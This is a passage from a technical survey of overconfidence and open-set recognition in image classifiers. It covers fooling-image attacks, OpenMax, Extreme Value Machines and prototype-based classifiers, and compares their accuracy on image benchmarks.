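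Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. With the original search budget, evolving individual pixels fooled the transformer most easily, giving a median confidence of 95 percent, compared with 29 percent on ResNet-50 and 26 percent on AlexNet. They also devised a simpler attack that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if the target class becomes more probable. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 97 percent or more on all three networks, with fewer than 4 percent of the pixels changed. Retraining on fooling images protected ResNet-50 against pixel evolution, lowering the median from 80 to 3 percent. But the simpler attack, with three times as many attempts, still reached at least 97 percent on every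 retrained network.

### Inside the range of real images

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not explain fooling images, which have valid pixel values. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because their pixels lie between 0 and 1. When a uniform noise image is scaled by a factor of 8.1, about 88 percent of its values exceed 1. After Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled images back to the valid range, the ordinarily trained networks were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of them. This experiment shows that networks can be very confident on nonsense within the valid range, but the result does not follow from the theorem.

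Most unseen inputs are not extreme. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has much the same brightness and contrast as the training photographs. For such inputs, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite of what the theorem might suggest. Across eight datasets, the less the test data resembled the training data, the closer a network's predictions came to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction gives every class the same probability. They attribute the effect to features that shrink on unfamiliar inputs, so that the network's constant terms dominate the output.

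The two results are compatible because the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues limits inputs to a length of at most 1, whereas Hein and colleagues let the length grow. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling an input doubles every logit, so an image with nearly equal logits at normal brightness can reach 99.9 percent confidence when scaled far enough. Some inputs in Kang and colleagues' tests, including digits altered to deceive the network, instead moved its output away from the constant prediction. These tests mostly used known classes in unfamiliar styles, so they provide only indirect evidence about unseen classes.

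Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, similarly found that points far from the data fall into regions of high confidence in low-dimensional examples, but that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs moderately well on common image benchmarks. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its top probability averaged 80 percent on known classes and between 36 and 48 percent on five collections of unfamiliar images. Many known images also got modest probabilities, so the two sets of scores overlapped, and the threshold that accepted 95 percent of known images also accepted between 53 and 72 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

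ACET barely changed these figures. Tang and colleagues propose training instead on artificial images generated from points between clusters of training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on images of house numbers from 84 to 13 percent, but only from 86 to 65 percent on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the classifier still accepted between 49 and 68 percent of unfamiliar images.

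### Changing the limit

Several designs prevent confidence from tending to 1. A Bayesian network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights, and *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the problem mainly to using a single setting. With two classes, the average logit and the uncertainty about it both grow in proportion to distance from the training data, so confidence levels off below 1, though not necessarily at one half, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out.

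Other designs ensure that the known classes lose probability far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that their joint confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably outweighs the known classes far from the data. These proofs apply only in the limit of infinite distance, so they don't bound confidence on an ordinary photo of an animal absent from the training data.

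Many newer networks behave differently far from their training data, although they weren't designed to. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten has no effect on the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers. They proved that a single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps its average output over random starting weights within a fixed bound for every input. Without one, some training sets make this average grow without limit. They also showed that no bound covers every layer-norm network that minimises the training error, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

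Bounded logits keep confidence below 100 percent, but the limit can be very close to 100. If the top logit of a ten-class network can exceed the others by at most 10, its confidence can still reach 99.96 percent. ViT-B/16 has a layer norm just before its output layer, which bounds its logits for every possible input, yet the blank-image attack reached a median confidence of 99.6 percent on it.

Normalising the feature vectors themselves does not prevent fooling either. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. They scaled each feature vector to length 1 and compared vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which cannot exceed 1 however extreme the input. For DINOv3, they represented each ImageNet class by a prototype, the average feature vector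 of 50 of its images. They started from a white image, changed one value at a time, and kept any change that raised the image's similarity to a chosen prototype.

On average, less than 1 percent of the values in the resulting images had been changed. Their median similarity to the chosen prototype was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for real images of the class, though their mean similarity was lower, at 0.54 compared with 0.58. In 86 percent of cases, the chosen prototype was the closest of all 1,000. Making the same number of changes at random left the success rate near chance, so nearly blank images rarely match a chosen class unless someone searches for ones that do.

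## Scores that fall with distance: how a threshold bounds the accepted region

If a classifier's score falls towards zero in every direction away from the training data, a threshold on that score bounds the accepted region. A threshold on softmax confidence cannot do this, because confidence can stay high or even rise as an input moves away from the data. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) introduced compact abating probability (CAP) models, whose scores fall in the required way. "Abating" means that the probability of class membership decreases as a point moves from known data towards open space. "Compact" is the mathematical term for closed and bounded, and it describes the region accepted after thresholding.

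The argument is short. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from a point $x$ to the nearest training example of a class, and suppose the class score $s(x)$ obeys

$$s(x) \le A(\rho(x))$$

where $A$ is a function that decreases to zero. If the classifier accepts $x$ only when $s(x) \ge \theta$, for some positive threshold $\theta$, then every accepted point has $A(\rho(x)) \ge \theta$. It must therefore lie within the distance $r_\theta$ at which $A$ drops to $\theta$. The whole accepted region fits inside balls of radius $r_\theta$ around the training examples, and finitely many balls have a finite volume. With $A(\rho) = e^{-\rho^2}$, a threshold of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.83, and a threshold of 0.01 gives 2.15.

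*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) defines open space as everything farther than a chosen distance $r$ from all training examples. If the threshold is high enough that $r_\theta \le r$, no accepted point lies in open space, so the open space risk is zero.

### Sums and projections

Bendale and Boult also proved that a weighted sum of CAP models can have zero open space risk at a suitable threshold if no weight is negative. If a sum of ten terms reaches $\theta$, at least one term must reach $\theta/10$, so the point lies in that term's bounded region. All accepted points therefore lie in the union of ten bounded regions, which is also bounded.

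Two common density models are the Gaussian mixture, which describes a class as a weighted sum of a few bell-shaped densities, and the kernel density estimate, which averages small bell-shaped densities, one centred on each training example. A positive threshold on either density gives a bounded accepted region, but that region can still include empty space in the middle of the data. For example, if a class's examples form a wide ring, a single Gaussian fitted to them peaks at the centre, where there are no examples.

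The threshold must apply to the scores themselves. Bendale and Boult warn that if softmax first converts distances into class probabilities, a point far from every class gets a probability near 1 for the nearest one.

A second theorem extends the guarantee to linear transformations, including projections that discard some dimensions. A bounded region in the projected space corresponds to an endless cylinder in the original space, so the proof cuts the cylinder off at the outer ball that contains the data. If that ball has radius $r_o$, the bound on the accepted volume in open space grows by a factor of $2r_o$ for each discarded dimension. With $r_o = 5$ and ten discarded dimensions, the total factor is ten billion.

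The theorem's guarantee of zero risk is also weaker than it looks, because the theorem defines open space after projection as the projection of the original open space. A point that is far from the data only in a discarded direction is projected into the same region as the data, so the projected open space covers the training examples too. A classifier with zero risk by that definition would have to reject practically everything near them.

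Bendale and Boult applied their theorems in Nearest Non-Outlier, which extends a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. After a learned linear projection $W$, the score for class $i$ is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\left\| W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \right\|$$

where $\mu_i$ is the class mean. The score peaks at the mean and falls in a straight line to zero at distance $\tau$. The system outputs "unknown" if the input is farther than $\tau$ from every mean. In a test with 500 known and 500 unseen ImageNet classes, it improved on the ordinary nearest-mean classifier by almost 74 percent. The comparison is lopsided, because the ordinary classifier cannot reject anything. The 1-vs-set machine, which can, did slightly better than Nearest Non-Outlier when both knew only 50 classes.

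### The sign of the bias

A support vector machine with a radial kernel seems to meet the same conditions, because it scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Its score is

$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x_i - x\|^2} + b$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for examples of the class and $-1$ for the others, the weights $\alpha_i$ are not negative, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The classifier accepts $x$ if $f(x)$ is positive. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the accepted region is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative.

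Far from all the stored examples, every exponential is close to zero, so $f(x)$ approaches $b$. The classifier therefore rejects every sufficiently distant point if $b = -0.3$ and accepts them all if $b = 0.3$. If $b$ is zero, neither result is guaranteed, because it depends on whether the sum approaches zero from above or below.

Ordinary training can produce a positive or negative bias. In a two-dimensional example by Mendes Júnior and colleagues, one class got a positive bias, so the classifier assigned all the distant space to that class. They add a penalty to training that makes the bias negative if the penalty's weight is high enough. Raising the acceptance threshold above the bias $b$ would also bound the accepted region.

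The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), introduced in the 2014 paper on CAP models, uses a different safeguard. For each class, a one-class SVM, trained only on that class's examples, first estimates the probability that the input belongs to the class. If this estimate is 0.001 or less, the system rejects the input for that class. Otherwise, a two-class SVM estimates the probability that the input belongs to the class and the probability that it belongs to none of the other known classes. The final score is the product of these two probabilities.

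Both probabilities come from Weibull curves, which extreme value theory uses to model unusually large or small values. But Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that the one-class model, not extreme value theory, bounds the W-SVM's region. A related method, PI-SVM, fits a Weibull curve without a one-class model and can leave an unbounded region if the bias falls within the range of scores used for the fit.

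### Why extreme value theory

Extreme value theory helps choose the distance from a class beyond which a classifier should reject an input. That choice depends on the most distant genuine examples of the class, which are few. The many ordinary examples would largely determine the shape of a bell curve fitted to all the distances, so the curve could be badly wrong about the distant ones.

The Fisher–Tippett theorem gives a reason to model the extremes separately. Draw many independent values from a distribution and keep the largest. If the distribution of that maximum settles down as the number of draws grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, it must settle into one of three families. The theorem plays the same role for extremes as the central limit theorem plays for averages, so an engineer can choose a curve for the tail without knowing the distribution as a whole. For the smallest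 of many distances, which cannot go below zero, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, derive the Weibull distribution. The probability that a Weibull variable is at most $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ the shape.

The theorem describes a limit, so it does not determine how many observations belong to the tail. It also applies only to the distances an engineer can measure, all of which come from known classes.

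### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) brought these ideas to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer. OpenMax works on the activation vector $v$, which contains all of a network's logits. For an ImageNet network, $v$ is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, with one dimension for each class.

The calibration uses only training images that the network labels correctly. For each class $j$, it averages its images' activation vectors to get a mean $\mu_j$, measures each image's distance from that mean, and fits a Weibull distribution $F_j$ to the largest distances (the top 20 in the ImageNet experiments).

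For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and adjusts the top $\alpha$ of them, for example ten. The class $j$ in position $i$ gets the weight

$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_j\!\left(\|v - \mu_j\|\right)$$

and its logit becomes $\omega_j v_j$. The amount removed from all the logits goes to a new "unknown" score:

$$\hat v_0 = \sum_j (1 - \omega_j)\, v_j$$

Softmax then runs over the 1,000 adjusted logits and the unknown score together. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a further threshold.

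Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for baseball, 4 for the runner-up, and about 0 for the other 998 classes. Softmax gives baseball a probability of 95 percent. Suppose also that the image's activation vector is farther from the baseball mean than nearly all real baseballs are, so that $F = 0.99$, and that $F = 1$ for the runner-up. With $\alpha = 10$, the baseball logit falls to 1.09 and the runner-up's to 0.8. The unknown score is 12.11, which gives the unknown class a probability of over 99 percent. If its distance from the baseball mean had been typical of baseballs, with $F = 0.05$, the probability of baseball would have been 93 percent.

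OpenMax relies on the pattern of logits across all the classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish. A fooling image, evolved to score highly for one class, usually doesn't reproduce that pattern. In two of Bendale and Boult's examples, fooling images had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.98 for the target class, and OpenMax reduced both to 0.00. It has more difficulty with real images of unseen classes. An unseen species of shark may produce a pattern similar to that of a known one, only weaker, so OpenMax also applies a threshold to the winning probability.

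Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, using a trained AlexNet. Of these images, 50,000 belonged to known ImageNet classes, 15,000 came from 360 categories that an earlier edition of ImageNet had included, and 15,000 were fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3 percent of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3 percent) than the plain network, which never rejects. OpenMax's F1 score was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activations.

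The test counts fooling images and unseen classes together, and Bendale and Boult single out fooling images as those OpenMax rejects very well. The combined result therefore probably overstates how well OpenMax detects new classes. Geng and colleagues say that an attacker who works on the internal representation can also defeat OpenMax. They add that ordinary training does not directly train a network to place a class's images near their mean, a problem that trained prototypes are meant to correct.

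Bendale and Boult also give a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk in activation space. The proof treats the score as a CAP model, but the reweighting only works as intended when the top logits are positive. If an image's logits are all close to −100, it is very far from any class mean, and every $F$ is about 1. With $\alpha = 10$, the top class's logit becomes −10 and the next one's −20, while the unknown score is −450. The top class then gets a probability above 99.99 percent, which increases as the logits become more negative. Unlike ordinary softmax, OpenMax gives different probabilities when a constant is added to every logit. A network may never produce such logits, but the accepted region in activation space is unbounded in that direction.

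### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax summarises each class by one mean. The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues gives every training example a region of its own and sets the size of that region by the distance to other classes. For an example $x_i$, it takes half the distance to each of the nearest examples from other classes and fits a Weibull distribution to those values. The probability that a new point $x'$ falls inside the region is then

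$$\Psi_i(x') = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\|x_i - x'\|}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

A class's score is the highest $\Psi$ among its examples, and the system answers "unknown" if no class's score reaches the threshold $\delta$. To save memory, it discards examples that others in the same class cover.

Each $\Psi$ falls to zero with distance, so the machine is a CAP model. The radius of acceptance around an example is $\lambda_i(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$, which is 6.2 when $\lambda_i = 5$, $\kappa_i = 4$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Because $\lambda_i$ grows with the gap to other classes, a class with no close neighbours in the training set gets a large region. If one training class is a kind of bird and the rest are vehicles, the classifier may accept many other birds. Geng and colleagues report the more general concern that relying on the geometry of the known classes is risky when unseen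 classes are arranged differently.

On a dataset of letters described by 16 features, with 15 letters known and up to 11 unseen, the Extreme Value Machine performed about as well as the W-SVM and stored far fewer points. On ImageNet, using features from AlexNet, it clearly outperformed Nearest Non-Outlier. Rudd and colleagues used cosine similarity there because ordinary distance worked poorly. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector, so the accepted region becomes a set of cones that extend without limit. The version that did well on ImageNet therefore lacks the bounded region that the theory guarantees in ordinary feature space.

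The size of the tail also mattered more than any other setting. The size selected by validation was 75 points for the letters, about 0.5 percent of the training data. For ImageNet it was 33,998 points, about half of the training data, which is hard to treat as a set of extreme values. Rudd and colleagues suggest that the larger tail was needed because a space with 4,096 dimensions has many more directions in which a point can lie on the boundary, but they acknowledge that the theory provides no principled way to choose the size.

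### Bounded does not mean small

If a class's training data fill a ball in 100 dimensions, and the accepted region is a ball with a 10 percent larger radius, the accepted region has about 13,800 ($1.1^{100}$) times the volume of the data's ball, so more than 99.99 percent of the accepted region lies outside the data's ball.

The number of unseen inputs a classifier accepts depends on more than the volume of its accepted region, so this example adds an unseen class. The known class has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unseen class has the same distribution except that its mean is 5 units away. The classifier accepts any input within a chosen radius of the known class's mean.

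| Known inputs accepted | Radius | Accepted volume, relative to the first row | Unseen inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.97 | 1 | 6% |
| 95% | 11.15 | 75,000 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 12.22 | 740 million | 92% |

All three regions are bounded and the known class is modelled perfectly, yet half the unseen inputs pass at the usual threshold, which accepts 95 percent of known inputs. A flat boundary halfway between the two classes' centres would put 99.4 percent of inputs on the correct side, but drawing it requires knowing in which direction the unseen class lies. Distance from the mean instead adds up the variation in all 100 directions. For known inputs, the squared distance averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and moving the centre by 5 units adds only 25 to that average.

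The theorems guarantee that a suitable threshold exists, but not that it is useful. Bendale and Boult write that at the threshold with zero open space risk, "there may be minimal or no generalization ability", so the system may reject most new examples of the known classes. Performance depends heavily on where the engineer sets the threshold, but the engineer lacks the information needed to set it well.

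The W-SVM's recommended threshold is half the openness of the problem, so it depends on how many new classes will turn up. Rudd and colleagues used this rule in the letters test, where the threshold is 0.072 with 15 known letters and all 11 unseen ones, and zero with no unseen letters. Geng and colleagues also object that the W-SVM uses the same threshold for every class, although classes may be spread out very differently. In *GHOST*, a 2025 paper that introduces a Gaussian-based method, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues argue that overall performance figures can hide differences between classes.

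For OpenMax, Bendale and Boult tuned the settings on training images and a sample of images from outside the known classes. They describe this as basic calibration, since nobody can test all possible unknowns. Nearest Non-Outlier and the Extreme Value Machine use cross-class validation, which treats some training classes as unseen and picks the settings that best separate them from the rest. For Nearest Non-Outlier, Bendale and Boult considered only values of $\tau$ that kept recall at 90 percent or more, so the system could not score well by rejecting everything.

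Cross-class validation is probably the most sensible of these procedures, but how well it works depends on how closely the stand-in classes resemble the ones that appear later. Suppose the stand-in classes in the 100-dimensional example were centred 10 units from the known class instead of 5. The loosest threshold in the table would look excellent, because it would accept 99.9 percent of known inputs and between 1 and 2 percent of stand-in inputs. But it would also accept 92 percent of inputs from the unseen class centred 5 units away.

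## Prototype classifiers: what distance adds and what it does not

OpenMax uses distance only after training. In *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced the softmax layer with prototypes and trained the whole network on distances to them. They objected that softmax divides the whole feature space among the known classes, which is also the argument behind open space risk. They also plotted the features of a digit network and found that the gap between two digits was sometimes smaller than the spread within a single digit.

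A prototype ties each class to a point in feature space, so inputs that land far from every prototype should stand out. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) write in *Managing the unknown*, a survey of open-set recognition, that prototypes make classes more compact and so create clearer boundaries between known and unseen classes. But, as Bendale and Boult warned, converting the distances into class probabilities with softmax removes this benefit.

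### Architecture and training

As in an ordinary convolutional network, the lower layers turn an image $x$ into a feature vector $\varphi(x)$. The system stores a prototype $m_c$ for each class $c$ in the same feature space and labels an image with the class of the nearest prototype. The design allows several prototypes per class, but when Yang and colleagues tried one to five on CIFAR-10, one gave the highest accuracy.

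Training adjusts the prototypes and the network together. It converts squared distances into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-\gamma \|\varphi(x) - m_c\|^2}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\gamma \|\varphi(x) - m_k\|^2}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of known classes, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. For an image of class $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which Yang and colleagues call distance-based cross-entropy. If the squared distance is 1 to the right prototype and 4 to the only other prototype, and $\gamma = 1$, then $p_y$ is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Training lowers the loss by bringing each image closer to its own prototype than to the others.

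The change does not reduce closed-set accuracy. On the MNIST digits, the prototype network labelled 99.28 percent of test images correctly, compared with 99.08 percent for softmax.

### Why the boundary stays linear

The squared distance to a prototype expands into three terms:

$$\|\varphi - m_c\|^2 = \|\varphi\|^2 - 2\,m_c \cdot \varphi + \|m_c\|^2$$

The term $\|\varphi\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the formula for $p_c$ divides one exponential by the sum of all of them. That leaves

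$$p_c = \frac{e^{2\gamma m_c \cdot \varphi - \gamma\|m_c\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{2\gamma m_k \cdot \varphi - \gamma\|m_k\|^2}}$$

This is an ordinary softmax layer with weight vector $2\gamma m_c$ and constant $-\gamma\|m_c\|^2$. The only term that recorded how far the input lies from everything has gone. Two classes are equally probable where

$$2\varphi \cdot (m_k - m_c) + \|m_c\|^2 - \|m_k\|^2 = 0$$

which is a flat boundary. Yang and colleagues derive this equation themselves, and acknowledge that their classifier still separates the whole feature space and cannot reject unseen classes in this form. Using several prototypes per class gives boundaries made of several flat pieces, but they still divide the whole space.

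Most softmax layers can also be rewritten as prototype classifiers. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the feature space has at least $K-1$ dimensions, some choice of that vector almost always makes the weights and constants match those of a prototype classifier. A threshold on prototype probabilities therefore has no geometric advantage over one on softmax probabilities.

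Suppose two classes have prototypes at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and $\gamma = 1$. The table gives the probability of the right-hand class at four points. The last column uses plain distances in the exponentials instead of squared ones.

| Point | Distance to $(1,0)$ | Probability, squared distances | Probability, plain distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
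| $(10, 0)$ | 9 | more than 0.999999 | 0.88 |
| $(1, 10)$ | 10 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

With squared distances, the point $(10, 0)$ gets a higher probability than the nearest prototype, although it lies 9 units away from that prototype. Its squared distances to the two prototypes are 81 and 121, a difference of 40, and the difference grows as the point moves outwards.

Plain distances prevent that growth. The distances to the two prototypes differ by at most 2, the distance between the prototypes, so the probability never exceeds 0.88. It reaches this maximum at the right-hand prototype and at every point to its right on the horizontal axis. A threshold of 0.85 therefore accepts all of these points, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects all of them, including the prototype.

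A limit on the distance itself solves the problem. If the classifier rejects anything more than 2 units from every prototype, it accepts $(0.5, 0)$ and rejects both $(10, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$. Nearest Non-Outlier puts the same kind of limit on the distance to class means.

Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, build the limit into the probabilities. They give each class a learned threshold $\tau_c$ and the score $g_c = -\gamma(\|\varphi - m_c\|^2 - \tau_c)$, then compute

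$$p_c = \frac{e^{g_c}}{1 + \sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an "unknown" class with a fixed score of zero. Because that score doesn't depend on $\varphi$, the term $\|\varphi\|^2$ no longer cancels. With $\tau_c = 4$ for both classes in the example, the prototype at $(1, 0)$ gets a probability of 0.96 for its own class, while $(10, 0)$ gets a probability of nearly 1 for "unknown". A class outscores "unknown" only within $\sqrt{\tau_c}$ of its prototype, here 2 units. Training still sets $\tau_c$ using only known classes, with the other known classes as negative examples, so the radius may not suit an unseen class.

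### The prototype loss

Yang and colleagues' remedy for the linear boundary is a second term in the training objective, the prototype loss:

$$-\log p_y + \lambda\,\|\varphi(x) - m_y\|^2$$

It penalizes the distance between an image and its own prototype, regardless of where the other prototypes are. A larger $\lambda$ gives tighter clusters. In the digit experiments, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 visibly tightened the clusters, while accuracy stayed at about 99.3 percent.

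The prototype loss also has a probabilistic reading. If the features of class $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m_y$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the negative logarithm of their density is

$$\frac{\|\varphi(x) - m_y\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Minimising the prototype loss therefore fits the Gaussian by maximum likelihood, with its spread fixed in advance. An ordinary density model is fitted to fixed data, but here the network also learns the features that the Gaussian is fitted to. A network that mapped every image to a single point, with all the prototypes there, would have a prototype loss of zero. The cross-entropy term prevents the known classes from collapsing in this way, but no term keeps unseen classes away from them.

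The prototype loss doesn't change the boundary equation, which holds wherever the prototypes are. Its benefit depends on a limit on how far an accepted input can be from its prototype. Suppose 95 percent of a class's images lie within 2 units of their prototype, and training shrinks this radius to 0.5. An engineer can then cut the limit to a quarter of its previous value, which in ten dimensions reduces the accepted volume about a millionfold.

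Whether the classifier then accepts fewer unseen inputs depends on where their features fall. The same network computes features for a handwritten 9 and a letter q, so training that pulls the features of 9s towards their prototype may well pull those of the q there too. *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) concludes, from plots of features learned with the prototype loss, that compactness alone leaves some open space risk.

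Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of the prototype loss in networks that also used learned distance thresholds. The loss raised the average AUROC slightly but consistently, from 93.8 to 94.3 percent with CIFAR-10 as the known data and from 79.2 to 80.9 percent with CIFAR-100.

### Rejecting photographs with a digit network

To test rejection, Yang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and ran them on the MNIST test digits and the CIFAR-10 test photographs, which contain no digits. They compared three familiarity scores at a range of thresholds. The table shows the thresholds at which each score accepted about 99.2 percent of digits.

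| Familiarity score | Digits accepted | Photographs accepted, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 99.14% | 7,483 |
| Prototype probability | 99.21% | 369 |
| Distance to the nearest prototype | 99.20% | 1 |

Most of the improvement came before the classifier used distance as a score. The prototype probability cannot bound the accepted region any better than softmax, so the drop from 7,483 errors to 369 must come from where the trained network placed the photographs. A low top probability means a photograph's features lay near a border between digits. The distance score then removed nearly all the remaining errors.

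In a related test, Yang and colleagues added a class of photographs without retraining the network. They averaged the features of the class's training images and used the result as an eleventh prototype. Accuracy on the eleven classes was about 99.2 percent, so the photographs' features were close together and well away from those of the digits.

Both experiments are easy, since photographs of animals and vehicles differ from handwritten digits in style as well as class. The softmax network was probably also an unusually weak baseline. The networks in the rejection test reduced each image to two features, which is very few for ten classes. In a separate test with the same design and only 3 percent of the training digits, the softmax network labelled an average of 51 percent of test digits correctly, compared with 95 percent for the prototype network.

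### The Convolutional Prototype Network

*Convolutional Prototype Network for Open Set Recognition* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor to this system. It presents the compactness term as a generative loss and gives two rejection rules for different types of unknown input.

Cheng and colleagues compared a distance rule with a probability rule on the same trained prototype network. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six collections of unfamiliar images, the distance rule had an average AUROC of 93.3 percent and the probability rule had 90.1 percent. An ordinary network scored by its top softmax probability had 91.2 percent. The probability rule was better at detecting the network's mistakes on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 88.0 percent against 84.9 percent for distance. These results match the older distinction between rejecting ambiguous inputs and rejecting novel ones.

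The distance rule did worse than an ordinary network scored by its largest logit on one measure. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the distance rule accepted 39 percent of unfamiliar images, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary network.

### Class Anchor Clustering

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, fix the prototypes instead of learning them. They work in logit space, which has one dimension per known class, and place each class's anchor 10 units along its own axis. With $d_c$ as the plain distance to anchor $c$, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

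$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first term is cross-entropy computed from plain distances. Because it depends only on differences between distances, it has the same weakness as the plain-distance probabilities in the two-class example. The second term pulls images towards the correct anchor, with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the experiments. After training, the system moves each centre to the mean of the training images that it labels correctly.

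Miller and colleagues multiply an input's distance to each class centre by one minus that class's probability, and reject the input if the smallest product exceeds a threshold. They argue that this minimises open space risk, because inputs farther from the centres are more likely to exceed the threshold. The region of accepted inputs is bounded, but it can extend very far in some directions.

Suppose two classes have centres at $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. A point a quarter of the way from one centre to the other lies 3.5 units from the nearer one and scores 0.003. A point 1,000 units from the same centre, directly away from the other, scores 0.0007, so the system treats it as more familiar. A threshold of 0.003 would accept points more than 4,000 units away in that direction. Multiplying by the probability term undoes most of the effect of distance. The network may never place an image that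 far out, but the scoring rule doesn't prevent it.

The main experiments used six standard benchmarks and a small convolutional network, with five random splits into known and unseen classes. The table gives AUROC in percent. The Convolutional Prototype Network figures come from Sun and Dong's *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), and the others come from Miller and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Softmax | OpenMax | Convolutional Prototype Network | Class Anchor Clustering |
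|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 6 known and 4 unseen | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| House numbers, 6 known and 4 unseen | 88.6 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unseen | 67.7 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| 4 kinds of vehicle known, 10 of animal unseen | 81.6 | 81.7 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| 4 kinds of vehicle known, 50 of animal unseen | 80.5 | 79.6 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unseen | 57.7 | 57.6 | 63.9 | 76.0 |

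Both prototype methods beat softmax and OpenMax on every benchmark. Class Anchor Clustering beats the Convolutional Prototype Network by a wide margin only on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals. The Convolutional Prototype Network does better in tests where the unseen images come from a different collection than the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Sun and Dong list F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.88 for the Convolutional Prototype Network and between 0.75 and 0.78 for Class Anchor Clustering.

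Miller and colleagues also trained the network with parts of their loss removed. Without the pull towards the anchor, the AUROC on house numbers was 83.3 percent, lower than the softmax figure in the table. The full loss gave 94.2 percent in the same set of runs. They also tried center loss, which keeps ordinary cross-entropy on the logits and adds a pull towards a class centre. With fixed anchors, it reached 94.1 percent on house numbers and 76.5 percent on TinyImageNet, where the full loss reached 77.2 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making the classes compact, and little from computing class probabilities from distances.

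Fixed class centres worked slightly better than learned ones. Learned centres scored 76.4 percent on TinyImageNet, and the advantage of fixed centres grew with the number of known classes. Miller and colleagues suggest that each training batch contains too few images per class to place many centres reliably.

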